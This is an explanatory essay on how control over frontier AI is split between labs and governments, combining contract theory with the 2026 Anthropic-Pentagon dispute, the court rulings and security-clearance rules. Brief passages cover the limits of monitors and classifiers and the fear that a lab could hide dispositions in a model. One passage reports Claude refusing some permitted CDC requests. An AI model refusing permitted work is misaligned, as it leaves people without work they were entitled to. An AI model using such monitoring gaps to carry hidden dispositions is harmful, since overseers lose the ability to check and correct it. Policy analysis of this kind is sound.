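# Who decides when governments and AI companies control frontier AI together

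## What it means to control a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems existing at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are called AI labs and remain mostly in private hands. Governments nevertheless buy their products, vet their employees for secret work, provide public money and land for data centers, and occasionally issue orders. More than one party can therefore claim the right to decide, for example, whether a new model goes on sale, and the party with the legal right may not be the one whose decision takes effect.

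### How a model comes about, and where someone can refuse

Developing a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which a few companies design and even fewer manufacture. The chips sit in data centers that an AI lab owns or rents from a cloud company. The lab's staff choose the data, write the software and start a training run, in which the computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Further training shapes how the model answers and which requests it refuses. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough computers can run the model. In the usual commercial arrangement, the weights stay on servers that the lab or its cloud partner operates, and customers send requests over a network without ever getting a copy.

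Anyone who controls one of these ingredients can refuse to provide it. A government can block a shipment of chips, a cloud company can decline to rent out its computers, engineers can quit, and the holder of the weights can refuse to run them or hand them over. Some of these refusals are much more effective than others. Withholding chips hampers the next training run but has much less effect on a model that already exists. Weights are easy to copy, so a lab that has given out a copy cannot count on getting it back.

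### Six decision rights

A decision right is the power to settle one particular question about a model. Six of them cover most of what people mean by control:

1. Who can start a training run, and who can stop one?
2. Who holds the weights?
3. Who can release the model, and who can withdraw it?
4. Who sets the permitted uses?
5. Who chooses the people who work on the model and the people who may see it?
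6. Who allocates computing power between training, paying customers and everything else?

At a lab with no government ties, one management answers all six questions. The eight arrangements in the following sections (seven American, one Chinese) split the questions up in different ways, so all six have to be asked about each one. The power to forbid is only half of a right, since being able to block a release doesn't enable a government to make a lab release anything. One right can also weaken another. A lab that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up nearly all of its power to withdraw the model, and whoever allocates computing power can deny it to a training run that somebody else has approved.

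### Residual control

A contract can explicitly assign some of these rights, but it cannot cover every case, because nobody can list in advance all the uses of a technology that changes every few months. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract names, and residual rights, which cover everything it leaves out. It defines owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. Residual control is therefore the power to decide whatever a contract (or, by extension, a law) does not specify. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a certain number of books from a printer, and then news arrives that would make another print run profitable. Because the contract has no provision for another run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

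Their formal model has two firms and two dates. At date 0 the managers sign a contract, and each then makes an investment $a_i$ in the relationship. At date 1 somebody has to make decisions $q_1$ and $q_2$ about how to use each firm's assets. Grossman and Hart assume that no contract at date 0 can specify the investments, the decisions or the benefits; that by date 1 the relevant decisions have become clear enough to write down; and that the managers, who have the same information, can then renegotiate at no cost and split the gains evenly. Under these assumptions the assets end up in their most valuable use whoever owns them. Ownership matters because it fixes what happens if talks break down, which determines who pockets how much, which in turn determines how much each side was willing to invest in the first place. With separate owners, each manager invests up to the point where

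$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_i}{\partial a_i}\big[a_i,\phi_i(\hat q)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial B_i}{\partial a_i}\big[a_i,\phi_i(q(a))\big]=0 .$$

Here $B_i$ is the manager's benefit net of the investment's cost, $\phi_i$ measures how well the decisions suit firm $i$, $\hat q$ is what the owners would do without a deal, and $q(a)$ is the efficient choice. Half of the manager's incentive to invest comes from $\hat q$, even though the owners always reach a deal.

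Separate ownership comes close to the ideal when each side's benefit depends almost entirely on decisions about its own assets. If one side hardly cares about any of the decisions, the other should own everything. A frontier model in government hands fits neither case, since the lab and its government customer may both care intensely about what the model does. If they do, any allocation of residual control will discourage someone's investment, and the best allocation is the one that discourages the less important investment.

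The theory must be applied carefully when one party is a state. Grossman and Hart define an owner's rights as those the owner has not given away and no government has "taken by force". A government that loses a contract dispute may be able to change the law. The theory also assumes that both sides know the same things, which secrecy makes less likely.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed control of an asset to a single power, the owner's ability to exclude other people from using it. From this they derived the difference between owning a firm and hiring one. An owner can dismiss particular workers and keep the machines, while a dissatisfied customer can only drop the whole firm. A government that buys access to a model is in the customer's position.

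Hart and Moore also show why splitting up things that are useless apart is costly. Their illustration is a yacht whose galley belongs to the chef and whose hull belongs to the skipper, so that anyone who wants to put the yacht to use must strike a deal with both. Weights and data centers look rather like galley and hull. When a lab holds the weights and somebody else holds the machines, each can block the other. Finally, they separate control over an asset from a claim on its profits, a distinction that matters for any government that buys shares in a company and gets no say with them. (Hart later shared the 2016 economics prize with Bengt Holmström for research on contracts, which the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) introduces for lay readers.)

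### Formal and real authority

An owner who does not understand the choices on offer may end up approving whatever somebody better informed proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At a cost that rises with effort, she learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and he learns it with probability $e$. Her favorite project is worth $B$ to her. His favorite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, between zero and one, measures how far their interests agree. If she holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

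$$u_P = EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B-g_P(E),$$

with $g_P(E)$ the cost of her investigating. The first term covers the case where she knows enough to pick for herself. In the second she has learned nothing, he has learned something, and she approves his proposal. She does so because $\alpha$ is positive, and because some of the projects are bad enough that picking blind would be worse.

The more the principal investigates, the less reason the agent has to do so, since she will overrule him whenever she is informed and they disagree. Giving him formal authority raises his effort and lowers hers, but she loses control over the choice. In the basic version of the model, the agent does not respond to money. That is an odd assumption to apply to a company selling to a government, though Aghion and Tirole report that the model extends to an agent who does respond to money.

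Aghion and Tirole also find that real authority shifts to the subordinate when the superior has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. A small government office overseeing a lab that trains a new model every few months could easily face all three problems. When interests diverge enough, a subordinate also does better by withholding information that a superior could use to overrule him, so giving the government stronger formal power over labs could leave it knowing less. Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without permission and the superior keeps a power to stop him that is burdensome to use, so she uses it only when the stakes are high. A government that lets labs release models freely but can order one withdrawn has roughly this arrangement.

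### A worked example: the law is silent

Suppose an AI lab sells an agency the use of a model under an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law allows. A year later, the agency wants the model to combine purchased phone-location records, camera footage and social-media posts into a running record of where several thousand residents go and whom they meet. No statute mentions the technique and no court has ruled on it, so the contract doesn't settle whether the agency may use the model this way. The agency's lawyers argue that it may because no law forbids it. The lab's lawyers reply that an agency needs legal authority for what it does to people, and that the lack of a prohibition doesn't provide that authority.

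If the weights are on the lab's servers, the agency's requests go to machines that the lab operates, and the lab can set filters to block them. Blocking them prevents the surveillance, at least with this model. The agency may well be right about the contract, and it can sue, offer more money, find another supplier or look for a legal power to compel the lab, but in the meantime the lab's reading of the law governs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a broadly similar arrangement with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but the model runs only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, including classifiers, which are programs that flag particular kinds of content. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that nobody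 crosses its red lines, but how much it could stop in practice would depend on how much of a classified workload is visible to its software and staff.

If the model's weights are on the government's servers, the agency can run the model without asking the lab, which may never learn of the surveillance. Anthropic described its own position similarly to a federal appeals court in April 2026. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported the company's claim that it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, and Newsday (2026) reported its related claim that it cannot manipulate its model, Claude, inside classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in stressing this because it was fighting a Pentagon finding that it was a security risk as a supplier, but the technical point is plausible for any model that runs on a network its maker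 cannot reach.

In the second version, the lab can still sue if it finds out about the disputed use. It can also refuse to supply the next model, which will matter more the faster the old one falls behind. Any refusals it trained into the model stay in the weights until the customer retrains them away. But these remedies are slow or partial. The contract is the same in both versions, but they differ in which side must go to court and accept the other's decision until the court rules. Legal title may not differ either, since a lab can license a copy of the weights and still legally own the model. For the disputed use, possessing a working copy gives the customer most of the control that Hart and Moore expect ownership to provide.

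### When a state should do the work itself

If possession settles so much, a government might prefer to build and run its own models. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, offer the standard economic analysis of that choice, with prisons as their main case. A manager provides a service under a contract that fixes its basic features. He can also put effort $x$ into cutting costs, which saves $c(x)$ but damages quality by $d(x)$, and effort $y$ into improving quality, which is worth $v(y)$ after its own costs. (The letters here differ from the paper's.) The contract can specify neither effort, and neither breaches it. A private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without asking; an employee needs the government's approval for any change. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the gains that the government cannot get without this particular manager. Each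 unit of effort costs one, and the manager sets his effort accordingly:

| | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $c'(x)-d'(x)=1$ | $v'(y)=1$ |
| Private contractor | $c'(x)=1$ | $\tfrac12 v'(y)=1$ |
| Government employee | $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,[c'(x)-d'(x)]=1$ | $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,v'(y)=1$ |

The contractor ignores the damage $d$ and so cuts costs too much. He also improves quality too little, because he has to share the gain with the government. The employee does too little of both. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in this model, but its quality can be higher or lower. Contracting out is better when cost cutting does little harm, or when there is little room for cost cutting and employees are at least partly replaceable. Doing the work in-house is better when the damage from cost cutting nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements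 matter little or employees are close to irreplaceable, which gives them nearly as much incentive as a contractor to improve quality.

These results assume that the government and provider depend on each other once the contract is under way, that both can observe efforts and benefits that a court could not verify, and that they split the gains from renegotiation evenly. They also assume an official who wants only to benefit society. Hart and colleagues relax the last assumption to allow for corruption, which leads to too much contracting out, and for patronage, which leads to too little. Their model does not include an official who would turn the facility against the public, which is the concern in the surveillance example.

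The examples in "The Proper Scope of Government" support both private and public control of AI. The paper argues that weapons procurement should stay private because innovation matters enormously and the government can write performance requirements into the contract. It argues that foreign policy and the armed forces should stay public. A government changes its foreign policy constantly and would have to pay a contractor for each change. Contracting out armed force is more dangerous, because a company that owned the country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid what it asked. A general could try the same thing, but the government can fire a general on suspicion, while it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract to remove a company.

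Frontier AI, like the weapons industry, depends on innovation. But for most of the qualities a government cares about in a general-purpose model, nobody can yet write performance requirements as enforceable as those in a missile contract. A state that came to depend on one lab's model for its defense would also be exposed to something like the nuclear holdup. Competition among several labs should reduce that risk, but Hart and colleagues doubt that competition for a government buyer, rather than for consumers, by itself favors private supply.

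### Between private control and state ownership

The model allows only two possible owners, the lab or the state, and most real arrangements fall somewhere between them. At one end, a lab holds all six decision rights, subject only to the laws that bind every company. At the other, the state owns the weights and the data centers and employs the staff. A usage restriction, which forbids a customer certain uses, lets the lab keep part of the fourth right after a sale, while an "any lawful use" clause gives most of it up. Security clearances mainly affect who may see a model or work on it. A golden share, a small or symbolic state shareholding with special powers, can give the state a veto over the decisions named in its terms. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the site and equipment while a contractor employs the staff and runs the work. Hart and colleagues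 allow for this last kind of split in a footnote, where they suggest that the right to use a facility for a period may matter more than title to the building.

These cannot be ranked on a single scale from less state control to more, because a government can make the final decision on who sees a model and still have no say over whether the lab trains its successor.

Soft nationalization is growing government control of companies through many partial measures, without state ownership. A single contract or clearance does not amount to it. People who use the term usually also predict that governments will take stronger measures as their security worries mount. It is hard to say where ordinary regulation ends and soft nationalization begins. Hart and colleagues note that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract, and any incomplete contract as a regulatory policy. This suggests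 that the label matters less than who decides the cases that the policy or contract does not cover.

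## A defense contract: Anthropic against the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about two restrictions in a supply contract, and about who had the right to set a model's permitted uses. Within a week of an ultimatum, the government had labeled Anthropic a security risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products. By the end of September, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the label was lawful.

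### From an agreement to a blacklist

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Since March 2025 they have also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which they access through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling in mid-2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the parties dispute almost none of it.

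Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that pick and kill their targets without a person deciding). The Pentagon accepted both limits for about two years and granted Anthropic a facility clearance while they were in force.

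In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

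On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand official policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. After that, Michael could hardly grant Anthropic its two exceptions without going against Hegseth's written order.

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government widen what the contract permits without renegotiating it. Neither the lab nor its customer can change a usage restriction in the contract alone, but what counts as lawful use changes with the law. Although Congress and the courts make much of that law, the executive branch writes its own orders and department policies, and its lawyers are usually the first to interpret the rest.

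Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said the department had many other vendors and would never let them hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

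At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

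The paperwork came afterward, with Michael's four-page risk memorandum dated March 2 and Hegseth's formal determination made on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude off all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

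### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. By its own account, it accepted "all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic had refused, and relied on its cloud safety software to protect its red lines. OpenAI thus gave up most of the contractual limit and kept a technical one, whereas Anthropic had relied mainly on contractual limits.

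In a memo to his staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His opinion needs some discounting because OpenAI was about to take over his customer, but the safety layer does face a real difficulty. Whether a search of someone's records is lawful often depends on facts that never appear in the request, such as whether a judge has approved a warrant. A classifier that reads requests can catch crude abuses, but it will have much more trouble telling an authorized investigation of one suspect from a small piece of a surveillance program covering thousands of people.

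A technical limit at least works without the customer's cooperation, while a contractual one depends on the customer keeping its word.

### Two statutes

Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. On March 9 it filed one suit in the federal district court in Northern California and another in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the designations rest on separate statutory authority.

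| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | a person |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
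| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, August 27, 2026 | Lost 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those that run intelligence work, military command or weapons. The exclusion can extend to subcontractors whose products go into such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The section does not let him control other agencies' purchases or make contractors cut off unrelated business with the supplier. The government's lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no statutory basis.

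Section 4713 also permits exclusion, and its practical reach is wide. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), advised that contractors with the relevant clauses in their contracts may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products on government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. How far this extends to a contractor's general office functions depends on the case. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment described the statute as rarely used and noted that the Pentagon chose it over winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

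### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims against the agencies that had acted on those measures.

Judge Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. Much of her evidence on motive came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his risk memorandum that the danger grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

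The government replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same designation, because the contract terms were what mattered. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The restrictions had existed for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The government had also told the court that it feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights, so she concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. This inference is open to challenge, since the refusal itself might have convinced officials that they could not trust the company, but the government had the burden of proof.

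A government has more room to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a regulator. Lin held that the government did not have that extra room here, because a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott imposed on other companies go far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient test for customers.

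On due process, she found that the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so the government owed it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. A hearing would have had some value, because Michael's memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic could have corrected that quickly.

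She also read Section 3252 narrowly. She thought Congress was worried about covert acts such as planting malicious code, not about a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating with Anthropic for the department.

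The ruling still leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude, choose another vendor and refuse Anthropic's terms. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On April 8 it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case proceeded. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. At the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block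 US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion. The statutory question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, must mean something similarly hostile. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts, the majority gave the word its neutral sense of skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. The test then became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief on Anthropic's side.)

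Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that, on the facts, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory deliver altered versions. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In one well-documented case, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because of wartime urgency, since the Iran war began within days of the rupture, and noted that Anthropic was able to respond later. It accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation, concluding that Hegseth acted because the negotiations had failed.

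Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its wording and history that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She added that under the majority's reading, which treats controlling how a product functions as manipulating it, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department thinks unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation (quoted by CCIA). This objection is hard to answer within the majority's framework, because software companies routinely license their products for some purposes and not others, and many can enforce those terms remotely.

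### Why the courts disagreed, and where the cases stand

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the split. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy, while "a person" and "manipulate" need not. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on such differences to distinguish Lin's ruling. The cases also differed in scope. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the Section 4713 designation, while Lin was reviewing a designation along with the president's order and Hegseth's boycott. The posts announcing the order and the boycott contain the plainest evidence of anger at Anthropic's speech.

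Neither difference fully explains the constitutional rulings. Both courts had to decide why Hegseth acted in the first days of March and whether he could have waited to hear from Anthropic, and they reached opposite answers. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the secretary's judgment about national security. Lin thought the government had undermined that judgment by threatening to declare Anthropic essential to national defense and by continuing to negotiate a contract with the company after calling it an unacceptable threat.

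On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected one here, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. As of November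 20, 2026, the petition was pending and the Section 4713 designation stood.

The government also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, on April 2. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still paused when Lin issued her August decision. A final judgment normally makes an appeal from a preliminary injunction moot, so any serious review of her reasoning would have to come through an appeal of the August judgment.

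The surviving designation causes Anthropic's customers most of the harm that two would, because a defense contractor deciding whether to build on Claude has to plan for the ruling that went against Anthropic.

### Should a vendor hold a veto?

Both courts assumed that the Pentagon may refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The wider argument is whether a lab should insist on such terms.

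The government's case is about who answers for the use of force. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war into statute and funds the military, and officers who break those laws can face trial. Nobody elected Amodei. If a lawful operation depends on a company's permission, somebody outside that chain can stop it, for reasons the public may not share and at a moment the enemy chooses. Michael gave a concrete version in a sworn declaration. In a meeting on December 4, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. It is easy to see why a commander who may have minutes to respond to an attack would find this intolerable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a related complaint, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical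 supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". (Thayer also filed a brief for the government.)

One reply is that declining to sell for a particular purpose is different from commanding troops. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions when it bought the product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. The "approval role" in Michael's memorandum was the company's offer to consider exceptions. In another incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor, but the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department he did not object to it.

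This reply is stronger when there are several good suppliers. Once a military has built its planning and intelligence systems around one model, switching to another takes months, as the department's own 180-day deadline suggests. During that time, a term that looked like a seller's preference at signing can restrict operations. The Pentagon's best argument is therefore for settling the terms before it depends on a model, which it could do by buying only from vendors who accept them.

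Anthropic had different reasons for each of its restrictions. On autonomous weapons, it argued that its models were not reliable enough. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. A manufacturer that knows its product is unfit for a purpose has good reason to say so, and good reason to forbid that use if a mistake would kill someone. The Pentagon can answer that it tests every model before deploying it and can judge fitness for itself. The reliability argument would also no longer justify the restriction if models became dependable enough.

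Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind. Amodei told Michael that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Much of people's protection has come from the labor needed to watch them, and a model that can read millions of records removes that protection without any change in the law. Permission for "any lawful use" then covers surveillance that no legislature considered, and the argument gets stronger as models improve.

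The reply is that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that a company which writes its own view of privacy into a contract is legislating without a mandate. A different company could use contract terms for worse ends. This is a fair objection to relying on labs as a permanent safeguard, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to sell the capability in the meantime, because Congress may take years to act and the surveillance could begin at once.

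### Who had real authority

Anthropic could not have enforced either restriction by technical means. Judge Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Undisputed evidence supported the company's claim that it can neither watch nor shut off a deployed model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. To change Claude's behavior on Pentagon systems, the company must train a new model. The department and its cloud providers then test the model, and the department decides whether to deploy it.

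In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic had formal authority over the two forbidden uses, but the Pentagon had real authority over them. Calling Anthropic's power a veto therefore overstated it, since the company had only a promise.

There are still plausible reasons why the Pentagon fought so hard. Large bureaucracies tend to follow their contracts, because their lawyers insist on it and because contractors and subcontractors who breach terms can end up in court, so a promise can restrain them even when nobody is checking. Other labs were also watching, and a concession to Anthropic would have set a precedent for all of them. Lin thought the public announcements made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

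A third explanation is that officials at first misunderstood what Anthropic could do. In a declaration of March 17, Michael warned that the company might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They still feared that Anthropic might hide something in a future model that testing would miss.

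That narrower fear has some basis. A lab knows far more than its customer about how it trained a model, and nobody can yet identify all of a model's dispositions by inspecting its weights. But the same is true of every AI vendor, including OpenAI, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed in that the department had lost trust in the people who run it.

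### Mythos and dependence

Anthropic's next model also gave it bargaining power. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, the company announced Mythos, a new model that it would deploy for defensive cybersecurity under the name Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials before the release and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials held talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, and NASA were already deploying it.

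Lin saw this as evidence that the government did not believe its own accusation, since if it did, it would not give an intelligence agency the company's software. The D.C. Circuit majority was not persuaded and described the continuing work with Anthropic as limited. The officials may have sincerely distrusted the company but judged it more dangerous to go without its best cyber model than to use it.

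On that reading, the government depended on Anthropic more than it publicly acknowledged. It could exclude the company from contracts and threaten its revenue, but neither measure would give it Mythos. It was in much the same position as Hart and Moore's dissatisfied customer, who can drop a supplier but cannot keep the supplier's assets. The dependence had limits, because Hegseth had other vendors, and OpenAI had already accepted his terms. Anthropic's future bargaining power depends mostly on how quickly one of those rivals can match its newest model.

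## Security clearances and classified networks

Before the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk, the department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had vetted the company for 18 months and found it fit to handle Top Secret information. DCSA vets most companies that do secret work for the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the agency's finding, called a facility clearance, among the undisputed facts of the case.

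A facility clearance covers a company, but the company's software needs separate approval. Claude received this approval in June 2025 for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work.

### How a company gets cleared

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company on the grounds that it needs classified information to bid for or carry out a contract. A lab that nobody in government wants as a supplier therefore can't get a clearance, even if it guards its weights well.

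Once the company has a sponsor, it submits records of its structure and ownership, including a form on its foreign interests (described in *Companies in Mitigation Process*, an archived guide from 2020). It must be organized under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It also names a senior management official who is responsible for the whole operation, a security officer, and someone to run a program that detects insider threats. One employee can hold several of these posts, but everyone who holds one needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.

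Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, DCSA then looks at anyone else who holds a majority of the company's stock or can influence how the company is managed or how it performs classified contracts. DCSA can require such a person to get a clearance or let the company exclude them from classified information. An excluded director stays on the board, but the board passes a resolution stating that the director will not see classified material and holds no position from which to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts".

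A cleared company still has to get clearances for the individual employees who need access, and a further approval if it wants to store classified material itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects it regularly and can arrive unannounced. If the company falls short, the agency can invalidate the clearance, which stops new classified contracts, or revoke it. The agency can also terminate a clearance because the company no longer needs access, so a government that stops giving a lab classified work can end its clearance without accusing it of wrongdoing.

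### Foreign owners and directors

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest has and uses the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This doesn't automatically disqualify the company. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes several remedies that DCSA adapts to each case.

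| Remedy | Foreign investor's position | What the investor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns too few voting shares to name a director | Its shares, without classified access |
| Security control agreement | Can name a director but does not effectively control the company | A board seat and a voice in ordinary business |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Board seats and a voice in business, though the company may need a special finding before it sees the most sensitive secrets |
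| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Approval of major asset sales, mergers, pledges of stock, dissolution and bankruptcy |

Under a special security agreement, three cleared US citizens from outside the company join the board. They and the board's cleared managers form a committee that oversees classified and export-controlled matters. Under a proxy agreement, which is much stricter, three US citizens with no previous ties to the company or its foreign owner vote the owner's shares and run the company independently of the owner. DCSA must approve these three citizens.

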